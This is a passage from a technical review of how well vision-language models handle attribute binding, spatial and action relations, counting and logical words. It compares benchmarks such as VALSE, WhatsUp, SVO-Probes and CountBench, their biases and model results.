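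Dual encoders can avoid this fault. Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on artificial scenes, varying the share of possible objects that appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to reliably bind the attributes of the rest. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share rose from 30% to 40%. The vectors of successful models fitted a formula that multiplies attribute vectors together, much like the products in the algebra above. The same formula recovered almost no combinations from CLIP. It is still unknown whether web photographs and captions cover enough combinations for a model to learn such a rule.

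### Generative models

Generative models do not have to compress the caption into one vector before comparing it with the image, but early ones still had trouble with binding. One test asks whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. LLaVA-1.5, a generative model from 2023, did poorly on this test in a 2024 study. It uses CLIP's image encoder, and when Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors for the same task, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. LLaVA-1.5 therefore probably failed to use information that its image encoder supplied.

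By 2025, scores on ColorSwap were much higher, with GPT-4.1 reaching a group score of 91.08. It failed the other 8.92% of groups, but its GroupMatch score of 97.42 means that in about 70% of these failures, the correct pairing still scored higher overall. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better. The ColorSwap result also leaves open how well current models match attributes to objects in longer captions. *Where Does Composition Break?* found in 2026 that accuracy on attribute foils still falls as a caption mentions more attributes.

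## Can models tell who does what and what is where, and why are relation foils hard to make fair?

A relation foil can change where things are ("on" to "under"), what someone does ("shouts" to "smiles") or who does it to whom (the action roles). Role foils are the most demanding. A model can often recognise shouting from an open mouth, but to identify who is shouting at whom, it has to link the action to two people and then to the order of the words.

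### Text-only models on VALSE

VALSE has foils of all three kinds. Parcalabescu and colleagues gave them to five models that use images and to the text-only models GPT-1 and GPT-2, with these results for pairwise accuracy (in %, chance is 50):

| | Replaced prepositions | Replaced verbs | Swapped participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (text only) | 77.2 | 65.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 (text only) | 75.0 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
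| CLIP | 64.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| ViLBERT | 57.2 | 70.7 | 68.3 |
| ViLBERT, trained on several tasks | 67.7 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| LXMERT | 60.2 | 54.8 | 45.8 |
| VisualBERT | 39.7 | 49.2 | 44.4 |

On prepositions and swapped participants, both text-only models scored higher than every model given the image. The image helped enough to overcome the bias only on replaced verbs, where CLIP scored about nine points higher than GPT-2.

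As with ARO, this casts doubt on high scores but not on low ones. A model that scores 77% on the prepositions does no better than GPT-1 does without the images. The most informative items are the roughly 122 of 535 on which GPT-1 scores the foil above the caption, because their wording favors the wrong answer.

### Why the wording predicts the answer

Verbs have selectional restrictions, which are limits on what their subjects and objects can be. The subject of "throw" must be able to throw, so swapping the participants produces "A ball throws a tennis player", which a language model can easily identify as wrong. Replacing the verb can also violate these restrictions. Parcalabescu and colleagues say they are why bias is hard to avoid in automatically generated action foils. Swapping two people, as in the shouting example, avoids the problem, but many actions involve a person and a thing.

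Even when no rule is broken, the nouns in a caption make some verbs more likely than others. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) hid the verb of a caption and asked models to predict it. With the whole image also hidden, the correct verb was among the top five guesses about 60% of the time.

Prepositions also go with particular nouns. Cats sit on tables more often than underneath them, and houses stand above water, not below it. Some VALSE foils combined a preposition with nouns it rarely accompanies, even though a language model suggested the replacements.

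Requiring foils to be false probably made this worse. If "on" becomes "on top of", or "next to" becomes "near", the new sentence sounds natural but is usually still true. VALSE's entailment check removes such foils. The false replacements that remain, such as "underneath" for "on", describe an implausible arrangement for many pairs of objects.

Rewording the foils cannot remove a bias that comes from what people photograph. A second image that matches the foil would solve the problem, but people rarely photograph reversed scenes. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, report that a Google image search for a mug under, left of or right of a table returned no accurate pictures.

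### Left, right and near

Foils that swap "left" and "right" largely avoid the plausibility problem, since a mug is about as likely to stand to the left of a bowl as to the right. But the correct answer can depend on the viewpoint. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) give the example of a potted plant beside a bench that faces the camera. The plant is to the left of the bench from the viewer's point of view (the relative frame of reference), but to the right from the bench's (the intrinsic frame). A foil that replaces "left" with "right" is false in the relative frame but true in the intrinsic one.

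Liu and colleagues examined 616 true statements about left and right that people had chosen for photographs. Of these, 84% were true only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's own frame, and 5% in both. A test that accepted only the viewer's frame would therefore mark about one in nine of these statements as false. The object's own frame was more common when the statement mentioned a person (16% against 9%), presumably because people have an obvious front and back.

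Other relations are vague. Annotators often disagreed about "near" and "close to", but much less about "inside" or "part of". Liu and colleagues looked at 100 statements on which people disagreed and judged that about 30 were annotation errors and the rest were ambiguous.

### Changing the image instead of the caption

One remedy is to keep the sentence and change the picture. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, did this for 421 verbs. Their test, SVO-Probes, contains more than 48,000 pairs of an image and a sentence. For "A girl lies on the grass", one photograph might show exactly that and another a girl sitting on the grass. The name stands for subject, verb and object, and in other items the second photograph differs in the subject or the object instead. They built the test in four steps:

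1. They extracted combinations such as (girl, lie, grass) from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of web images with captions. Each had to occur at least five times and to have a counterpart that differed only in the verb.
2. They searched the web for five images of each combination and had three people check them. 58% of the images passed.
3. Annotators wrote a sentence for each image using the three words, which worked for 86% of the images.
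4. Three people compared the sentence with the matching and the non-matching image. 68% of the pairs passed.

Each sentence is true of one image and false of another, so a blind model averages 50% if matching and non-matching images count equally. Hendricks and Nematzadeh tested several joint encoders by asking whether each image and sentence matched. A model closely resembling ViLBERT had these results (in %):

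| Part that differs | Matching images accepted | Non-matching images rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Verb | 93.8 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
| Object | 94.4 | 52.4 | 73.4 |

The model accepted far too many foils, as ViLBERT did on VALSE's prepositions. That tendency lowers all three averages, but it does not explain why verbs scored lowest, with the best model reaching only 65.5%. Rarity does not explain it either, since verbs were hardest whether the word combinations were rare or common in the training data. Similarity in meaning also fails to explain it, because the contrasting verbs were about as different from each other as the contrasting objects, by a standard measure of word similarity.

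Part of the difference between verbs and objects may come from the photographs. Changing the object from grass to a beach changes the whole background, whereas lying and sitting can look much alike. The method's main weakness is that two photographs from a web search differ in many ways besides the tested word. Requiring common combinations also excludes the reversed scenes needed to test action roles. SVO-Probes therefore tests whether a model recognises an action, but not whether it can identify who is acting on whom.

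Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to spatial relations. They showed an annotator two COCO photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. The annotator then completed "The cat is ... the laptop" with a relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other. An ordinary statement can serve as the foil this way, so no one has to find a picture of a bizarre arrangement.

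At least three other people checked each statement, and 10,972 of 12,809 were kept, covering 66 relations. The check removed statements individually, so some probably lost their counterpart, leaving true and false no longer exactly balanced for every sentence. To handle differences in viewpoint, Liu and colleagues told annotators to accept a statement if it was true in either frame of reference. This makes the answers consistent, but "left" and "right" can both be correct for the same picture.

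Two people who had not seen the answers averaged 95.4% on a sample of 500 items. Among the models of the time, LXMERT reached 70.1% after training on other items from the set, and CLIP reached 56.0% without such training. LXMERT fell to 61.2% when the objects in the test had not appeared in its training items. The drop was largest for relations of distance, where the trained models fell from nearly 75% to chance. Being near an oven means a very different distance from being near a train, so a model cannot easily apply what it has learned about nearness to new objects.

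Models scored close to chance on relations that depend on which way something faces, such as "facing away from", even with familiar objects. The number of training examples for a relation was only weakly related to their accuracy on it. Training ViLT, another joint encoder, to identify the frame of reference, or viewpoint, raised its accuracy on left and right slightly, from 54.2% to 59.2%.

### Staging the photographs

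Kamath and colleagues made up for the shortage of reversed scenes by photographing their own. Their dataset, WhatsUp, contains 820 pictures in sets of four. Half show an object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table, chair or armchair. The other half show one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another on a black tabletop. A tripod kept the camera still, so little besides the object's position changes within a set.

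The model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each caption is right for exactly one picture in the set, so a model that cannot see the pictures cannot score above 25%. Left and right are always from the viewer's perspective. In a sample of 100, experts found the correct caption obvious every time.

The best of 18 models, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%. Two versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%. These failures were specific to position. When Kamath and colleagues edited some of the photographs so that one object was red, yellow, green or blue, four CLIP-type models chose the right colour every time, though they averaged 31% on position.

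To test whether a preference for common captions misled the models, Kamath and colleagues estimated how highly each caption scores with unrelated images and subtracted that from its score. This made little difference on WhatsUp, so such a preference cannot be the whole explanation.

The training data offer a better explanation. In LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train some CLIP models, only about 0.2% of captions contain a common spatial preposition. Some of those prepositions don't refer to anything visible, and writers follow no single convention for left and right. Matching images to captions during CLIP's training also rarely requires the preposition, just as it rarely requires binding.

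A small experiment supports this explanation. The word "background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, more often than all the tested prepositions combined. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "A behind B" with "B with A in the background", the average accuracy of two CLIP models rose from 52% to 67%, where chance is 50%. The models apparently had some information about depth that they did not use when the caption said "behind".

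Further training on statements about position in ordinary photographs raised a CLIP model's scores by an average of 14.6 points on COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, two companion tests made from existing photographs, but lowered its WhatsUp score by 4.3 points. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the unusual placements in WhatsUp may be one reason, which would mean that the model had partly learned where things usually are.

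Staging limits a test to what someone can arrange by hand. WhatsUp has few images, covers only household scenes and keeps the background almost empty. It would be much harder to stage thousands of photos of people kicking, chasing and carrying one another, with each action also shown with the roles swapped.

### Generating the scenes

Image generators can produce such scenes in quantity. *ROLECUE* (2026) contains 192 generated pictures of two people, one in a red shirt and one in a blue shirt, performing one of 12 actions such as kicking, feeding or carrying. Either person may be the actor, and the actor changes sides, so a model cannot rely on the actor always being on the left. The two sentences are equally plausible, which removes the bias that spoils VALSE's swapped participants. People checked the roles in every picture.

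A model has to connect each shirt colour to the right person before it can identify who is kicking whom, so an error may be a failure to bind colours rather than roles.

*Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) deliberately varies plausibility. For each verb, a language model writes pairs of scenes in which the subject and object swap places, so that one scene is ordinary and the other is possible but extremely uncommon. If a picture shows the uncommon scene, a model that relies on what usually happens will choose the wrong description. The test can reveal reliance on text, but it cannot distinguish this from difficulty in recognising strange pictures.

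Generated and edited images can also contain artefacts that have nothing to do with the relation, especially when changing an action or role requires redrawing whole bodies. ROLECUE generates every image, which avoids mixing generated images with photographs, but people still have to check each result.

### Better wording with a single image

SugarCrepe keeps one photograph per item and uses more natural foils. Its 1,406 replaced relations include changed verbs as well as changed prepositions. In one, a man sitting in front of a laptop becomes a man standing in front of it. Hsieh and colleagues report 97% for humans. Fifteen of the 17 CLIP models they tested in 2023 scored between 64% and 75%, and the two trained on the least data scored 52% and 58%. Relations were clearly harder than objects for the same 15 models, which scored between 91% and 97% on replaced objects.

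It is less clear how much of the 64% to 75% came from the images. Udandarao and colleagues' published averages imply that BlindCap, their text-only caption model, got between 81% and 82% of the replaced relations right, more than any of the 17 CLIP models. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) ran two further checks for shortcuts on 1,000 of the items. A rule based on caption length reached only 54.2%, while a classifier trained on some items and tested on others reached 61.0%, so length is only a small part of the remaining bias in the replaced relations. On both kinds of swap, the same sort of classifier stayed within two points of chance.

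### Which gaps have closed?

Current generative models have almost closed the gap to humans on simple spatial relations. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, repeated the tests by Kamath and colleagues with newer models. They also labelled the positions of objects in pictures of real rooms, with six possible relations. These are some of the results (in %):

| | WhatsUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial | Two objects in a room |
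|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Best model of 2023 on WhatsUp | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72.8 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.9 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4 | 87.2 | 93.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 87.0 |
| Humans | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 | not reported |

The WhatsUp results are the most convincing because models cannot find the right answer from the wording alone. But its photographs have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. Deng and colleagues call basic spatial relations in a single image "largely a solved problem". That fits the first three columns better than the last, where even GPT-5 was wrong 13% of the time. The rooms in that column are more cluttered than a black tabletop, and the six options include "in front" and "behind", which require judging depth.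 Models newer than GPT-5 may have narrowed this gap.

Relations across two views remained much harder. Deng and colleagues showed models two photographs of the same object from different positions and asked which way the camera had moved. GPT-5 scored 0.66, compared with 0.91 for humans and 0.50 for guessing. Swapping the two photographs reversed the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time.

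*Where Does Composition Break?* uses foils balanced against text-only models. On short sentences about a single object or relation, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 89.4% of the time and CLIP 68.9%. These figures combine objects with relations, so accuracy on relations alone may well be lower. Adding more relations to a full caption also hurt generative models less than it hurt most dual encoders.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) examines how generative models answer questions about left and right. It swaps either the positions of two objects in the picture or their names in the question, so that "Is the cup left of the bowl?" becomes "Is the bowl left of the cup?". Either swap reverses the correct answer. The method then copies internal values from the model's run on the original input into its run on the changed one, to see which ones restore the original answer. The values for the image mattered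 most when the picture had changed, and the values for the two object names mattered most when the question had changed. A model can therefore locate both objects correctly and still answer wrongly because it confuses which one the question is about.

There is less evidence that the gap has closed for action roles. GPT-4.1's group score of 69.75 on Winoground is far above the scores of 2022, but only some of Winoground's swaps exchange the participants of an action. VALSE's role swaps cannot show whether the gap has closed, because a current model could solve most of them from the wording alone. Tests like ROLECUE are better suited to measuring the gap, because both versions of each scene are equally plausible and both exist as pictures.

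## Can models count, and why are counting foils hard to make fair?

A counting foil replaces one number with another, so "there are four zebras" becomes "there are six zebras". Six zebras are about as plausible as four, so counting foils largely avoid the implausibility that spoils foils about actions and prepositions. But they have other problems: some numbers are far more common than others, a model can follow a rule such as "choose the larger number" without using the image, and a wrong number can be close to the correct one.

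### The number tests in VALSE

VALSE has three counting sets and a plurality set. The table gives pairwise accuracy as a percentage, with chance at 50%. The second model, the version of ViLBERT trained on several tasks at once, did best overall.

| Set | Items | True captions | Foils | CLIP | ViLBERT, several tasks | GPT-1 (text only) | GPT-2 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 868 | Any number | Any other number | 62.1 | 76.7 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
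| Small numbers | 900 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial | 691 | 4 or more | 0 to 3 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 45.3 |
| Plurality | 851 | One, or more than one | The reverse | 56.2 | 72.4 | 53.1 | 51.9 |

In the balanced set, each number occurs about as often in captions as in foils, and a cap on the items per number keeps common numbers from dominating. The small-number set tests whether models fail only because large numbers are rare in their training data. CLIP did no better on this set than on the balanced one, so rarity is probably not the main reason it fails.

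The plurality items require no counting beyond one, yet CLIP scored lowest on them. This may be partly because Parcalabescu and colleagues added phrases such as "exactly one" to both captions and foils, and people seldom write such phrases.

A model that favours common, small numbers should choose the foils in the adversarial set. LXMERT may be an example, since its score fell from 62.2% on the balanced set to 42.6% on the adversarial one. But in the adversarial set, the true number is always larger than the false one, so a model that always chooses the larger number scores 100% without using the image.

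Such preferences exist and vary between the two text-only models. GPT-1 apparently assigned the larger number a higher probability in most of these sentences, while GPT-2 slightly favoured the smaller one. CLIP's 57.5% is therefore hard to interpret, because it is above chance but 12 points below GPT-1's score without images. ViLBERT without the extra tasks scored 58.6% on the balanced set and 73.7% on the adversarial one. It may have favoured large numbers, or the adversarial items may have been easier because many of the false numbers are far from the true ones.

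A second set with the numbers reversed would separate counting from preference. Let a be the accuracy when the true number is the larger one and b the accuracy when it is the smaller one, with the same sentences in both sets. Then:

accuracy without the preference = (a + b) / 2

preference for larger numbers = (a − b) / 2

A blind model picks the same sentence whichever one is true, so b = 100 − a and the first figure is always 50%. GPT-1, for example, would score 69.5% on one set and 30.5% on the other.

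### Why balancing the numbers is not enough

Even if each number is equally common in captions and foils, a blind model can learn which numbers are paired. If the true numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the foils 2, 3 and 1, each number occurs once on each side, but a blind model that has learned the three pairs is always right, as with the coloured cups described earlier. A test maker could easily produce such a cycle by accident, for example with a program that makes each foil by adding one to the true number and goes back to 1 after 10. If the true numbers are evenly spread from 1 to 10, so are the false ones. But choosing the smaller number is right for nine of the ten pairs, and a model that also learns the exception, where 10 is true and 1 is false, is right for all ten.

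The remedy is to make "four" the caption and "six" the foil as often as the reverse, and to do the same for every other pair of numbers. This general symmetry condition is more practical for numbers than for most sentences, because the numbers from 0 to 10 form only 55 pairs. The nouns can still reveal the answer, since a model that cannot see the image will choose "four" if the sentence is about the wheels of a car.

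Counting foils are hard to balance because small numbers dominate both photographs and captions. Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, searched a collection of 400 million web images for captions whose number matched the objects shown. They found more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". Above six, people tend to write "many" or "a group of" instead of counting. If a test maker doesn't balance the captions by number and draws the false numbers at random, the true number is usually the more common one.

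Paiss and colleagues faced this problem when they made foils for training. They capped the numbers two to six at about 37,000 examples each, but had only about 7,000 for seven and 1,500 for ten. With randomly chosen false numbers, a rule that ignores the image and picks the more common number would still be right for roughly 70% of these pairs.

### When is a number false?

People can see at a glance that a picture contains three dogs, but they have to count thirty dogs one by one, which makes mistakes more likely. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people on frames from artificial videos containing 5 to 50 cubes or spheres. Their accuracy averaged 90.8% and fell gradually as the number of objects rose.

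VALSE's human check would miss many labelling errors of this kind, because the judges only had to say which of two captions fitted. If a picture of seven people is labelled "eight", judges will still prefer "eight" to "two". The adversarial set has the largest true numbers, yet 91.4% of its candidates passed the check, compared with 86.8% for the balanced set. Its higher pass rate may be due more to the wide gaps between true and foil numbers than to accurate labels.

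Many pictures also have no single correct count. A row of cars may continue behind a bus, and a van may or may not count as a car. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks for such cases. CAPTURe requires models to continue a visible pattern to infer how many objects are hidden, and PairTally puts two similar categories in the same picture. An apple and its mirror image could also count as one apple or two.

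The wording of the question matters too. When *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed "are there" to "are visible" in its questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 32.9% to 39.6%. Unlike "are visible", "are there" can refer to the world beyond the picture.

"There are three dogs" usually means exactly three, but it can also mean at least three. Someone with five chairs can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether they have three. On the "at least" reading, a foil with a smaller number than the caption is true, and this applies to every foil in the adversarial set with a number from one to three. Zero is an exception because it behaves more like "no". The judges evidently read the numbers as exact, since they rejected most of these foils. The ambiguity matters more if a model judges one caption at a time. For example, a generative model could count five dogs correctly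 and still answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows three.

Using only larger numbers in the foils would make them false on both readings, but the true number would then always be the smaller one, so a blind model could again score 100%. It is safer to write "exactly" in both sentences and use every pair of numbers in both directions.

### How far apart should the numbers be?

Suppose a model estimates the number of objects and prefers the caption whose number is closer to its estimate. If the true number is n and the false one m, it picks the true caption when

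|estimate − n| < |estimate − m|

Suppose a model estimates the count in an image, then chooses whichever is closer to its estimate, the true count n or the foil's count m. It goes wrong only if its estimate misses n by at least half the distance to m, in the direction of m. A model that sees 20 birds as 23 will reject "there are 40 birds" but accept "there are 24 birds". Two counting benchmarks can therefore give very different scores just because one uses larger gaps between the true count and the foil's.

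Chapus and colleagues' results show how large this effect could be. Their benchmark has 2,600 videos, 100 for each of 26 numbers between 5 and 50. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number for only 27.6% of them. GPT-5.4 did so for 25.7%, but its answer was within 10% of the truth for 70.5%. If it always preferred the caption whose number was closer to its estimate, it would reject at least 70.5% of foils whose number was more than 20% off.

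For this reason, most recent studies have the model give the number instead of showing it a caption and a foil. No false caption can then reveal the answer, though a model can still guess a common number.

### Favourite numbers

CountBench, which Paiss and colleagues published with their training method, has 540 web images, 60 for each number from two to ten. The model chooses among nine versions of the caption that differ only in the number. Always picking the same number scores 11.1%, but a model that can't see the image could do better on some captions. One mentions "The seven moai at Ahu Akivi", and a language model may have learned how many statues stand there. The images for larger numbers also tend to show simple collections of objects instead of real scenes, so a lower score for "nine" than for "three" is not due only to the number.

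In a 2023 test, CLIP chose the right number for 31.7% of the images and was off by 1.5 on average. When Paiss and colleagues used it to search for images with a specific number of objects, it often returned the same pictures for different numbers. For numbers above three, the pictures often showed an arbitrary number of objects. A search for "nine hearts" returned a picture with 11 hearts and the numeral 9 written in it.

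Paiss and colleagues raised CLIP's score to 75.9% by training it further on about 200,000 images whose captions stated the right number. They taught it to score each caption above a copy with a false number. Training on the same images without the false captions brought the score to only 44.3%. *CountCLIP* (2024) repeated the experiment with 2,000 counting images and much smaller batches. Its best score was 28.9%, up from 27.5% before training, so the method seems to need far more than 2,000 images.

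Newer models still favour certain numbers. LLaVA-Video-7B gave only 16 different answers to Chapus and colleagues' 2,600 videos, and five of them (20, 30, 50, 12 and 10) made up about 80% of its answers. It was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects, but its accuracy fell sharply at neighbouring numbers. It never answered 40, so it got every video with 40 objects wrong. A test that happened to use 20 and 50 would greatly overstate its ability to count.

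The numbers that models overuse are not always round. GPT-5.4 answered 39 at least 126 more times than it answered 37, 38, 40 or 41, and it avoided 30. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this pattern because they contain too few examples of each large number. In nine video benchmarks that Chapus and colleagues examined, the median count was never above five, and the three most common counts accounted for 45% to 93% of the videos.

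### Counting from memory

A model can also answer from what it has learned about an object instead of counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed five models images of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals and asked them to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time. *BaseRSI* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model can improve itself, quotes a typical piece of reasoning about a three-legged bird: "The animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs."

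These low scores could partly reflect how hard it is to see thin legs, so a comparison with unaltered pictures is useful. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, generated 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. A model that relied only on knowledge would get every normal picture right and every altered one wrong. The table shows accuracy in % on multiple-choice questions with four options:

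| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Humans | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The human figures are majority votes of 25 people, so individuals probably did somewhat worse, but the gap between people and models is far too wide for this to explain. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors, so most of these errors were not ordinary miscounts. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

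Alzahrani and colleagues tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the animal's name was not the cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that models recognise the animal and then recall the number. Warning the models that pictures might be altered raised accuracy by the same amount. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average. None of these measures came close to closing the gap.

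In a foil test, such pictures reverse the usual plausibility bias, because the more natural caption, "A rabbit with two ears", is false. The test would be fair if it used the same two captions for both the normal and the altered picture, as in Winoground.

### Mixed objects and longer descriptions

To reject "three black dogs" when a picture shows two black dogs and a white cat, a model has to count some objects and leave out others. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, tested this with plain drawings of triangles, squares and circles. Their benchmark, VLMCountBench, has pictures with one, two or three types of shape and up to 20 of each. The models had to count every type, and the table shows the share of these counts that were right, in %:

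| | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably when there is only one type of shape, but even the best model was wrong 40% of the time. Accuracy falls as more types are added, which they attribute to the mixing of types. However, each new type also brings as many as 20 more shapes, so pictures with three types contain roughly three times as many shapes as those with one. Crowding could account for some or all of the decline. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of shapes constant.

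Longer descriptions can also lower accuracy. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) made pictures of patterned objects and asked four open models either to count the objects or to count those with a certain pattern, colour and shape. All four models did worse with the longer question, even though the objects in the pictures were the same. The accuracy of the largest, a Qwen model, fell from 24.0% to 13.2%. Describing the background, though, often helped. Relative errors were mostly below 10% for fewer than ten objects and grew quickly beyond 30.

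### Where does the count get lost?

A model might miscount because it fails to see the separate objects, to combine them into a total, or to turn the total into a number word. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these steps with pictures of Go boards. They taught a small model to count characters in text up to 99 but black stones in pictures only up to 49, with white stones as distractors. The model counted up to 49 stones perfectly and failed every time from 50 on, even though it could use the higher number words when counting text. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, the highest number it had learned for pictures, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6.

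Pang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's image representation whether each point on the board held a black stone. Adding up the classifier's answers gave the right total for up to 120 stones. They conclude that the model represents the quantity but cannot connect it to the right word. The result does not fully support this. It shows that the model represents each stone, but not that it computes a total, because the researchers did the adding.

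A second experiment gives better evidence that the model represents a total. The model had to say whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could not name any number in that range.

Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards. Its accuracy began to fall above five stones and was close to zero at 15, while the total from the classifiers was off by less than 0.1 on average. But the stones were exactly the size of the model's image patches, which makes them easier to tell apart than objects in a photograph. Detecting the objects may be a larger part of the problem in photographs.

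Pang and colleagues argue that more training data alone will not solve the problem. Some models can nevertheless count much further. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dots nine models could count with at least 80% accuracy. Grok 4.20 reached 3 and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 7, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 150.

### Pointing while counting

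Children count better when they touch each object, and Jia and colleagues gave models a similar aid. A model could specify a position in the picture, and a program would draw a numbered tag there and return the marked picture. The program did not recognise objects itself, so the position of each tag depended on what the model had detected.

The tags rarely improved the answers. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 65.6% to 78.9%, the only clear gain among the nine models. On dots, GPT-5 mini dropped from 48% to 18%. Its tags landed about 25 times as far from their targets as those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it was mostly marking empty space.

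The tags are more useful for showing how a count goes wrong. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects but tagged only about 4 twice. To check whether models use the tags, the program secretly removed one. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing tag 84% of the time, which suggests that it was counting with the tags instead of guessing a number and drawing that many marks.

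In the same study, objects in photographs were much harder to count than dots. Without tags, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly on every dot picture in a sample with up to 60 dots, but on only 52% of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. No other model did better on those photographs, and the weakest scored 11%. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, the models scored between 59% and 92%.

### The newest models

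On CountQA, a 2025 benchmark of cluttered photographs, the best of 15 models answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues' DecoyCount, from October 2026, tests newer models on 1,586 pictures that each suggest a particular wrong number. Six bottles may stand in packaging printed with "24", or a mirror may double the apparent number of objects. Other pictures contain familiar objects with an unusual number of parts, lookalikes, or groups that a model may count instead of the items in them. Each wrong number would make a good foil, because something in the picture supports it.

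Models answered a plain question and then the same question with a hint, such as "Ignore numbers written in the image". These are four of the six models, with accuracy in %:

| | Plain question | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.2 | 49.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1 | 38.0 |

These scores are low partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that three slightly older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had all miscounted. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often current models miscount ordinary photographs. The ranking is more informative, since it agrees almost perfectly with the CountQA ranking across nine models.

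The hints show that many of the errors came from counting the wrong things rather than from failing to see the right ones. GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points with a hint that named the actual trap but only 3 with a hint to count carefully. For dense or irregular groups, however, the hints added less than two points on average, and most wrong answers were ordinary miscounts rather than the number that the picture suggested.

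## Do models understand "not", "and" and "or"?

Words such as "not", "and" and "or" determine what must be present or absent in a picture for its caption to be true, but they don't name anything in the picture themselves. If a photograph shows a car but no bicycle, "a car or a bicycle" is true and "a car and a bicycle" is false, although both captions mention the same objects.

### How logical foils go wrong

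A model can spot negation foils such as CREPE's from the word "not" alone, so Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe. VALSE's existence piece is a better test because many of its true captions are negative. The best model of 2022, the version of ViLBERT trained on several tasks, scored 95.6% on it, so at least one model of that generation could handle "no" in short sentences.

Most true statements about what a picture lacks are pointless. Nobody would write in a caption, for example, that a photograph of a kitchen contains no giraffe. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses captions that mention the absence of objects that often appear alongside the things in the picture. In one example, people are making pies at a table and the caption says there is no fork.

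"Or" causes a different problem. In logic, "or" is inclusive, so "A or B" is true if A, B or both are true. Changing "and" to "or" in a true caption therefore produces another true caption, which VALSE's entailment filter would discard. The new caption may still mislead, because someone who can see both things would normally say "and". A listener who hears "or" infers that only one is there or that the speaker is unsure. This kind of foil therefore tests understanding of what speakers imply rather than of literal meaning.

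Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) use such a foil in *Logic Unseen* to illustrate what they call the logical blindspots of CLIP. For a picture of a man holding a spatula and a pan, CLIP scored the caption with "and" at 28.98 and the same caption with "or" at 29.44. Zhou and colleagues count this as a logical error, but both captions are true. The foil is false only if "or" means "either ... or", which is closer to their definition of "or" as a choice of one option among several. Some of their medical foils are also true, because they join a true statement and a false one with "or".

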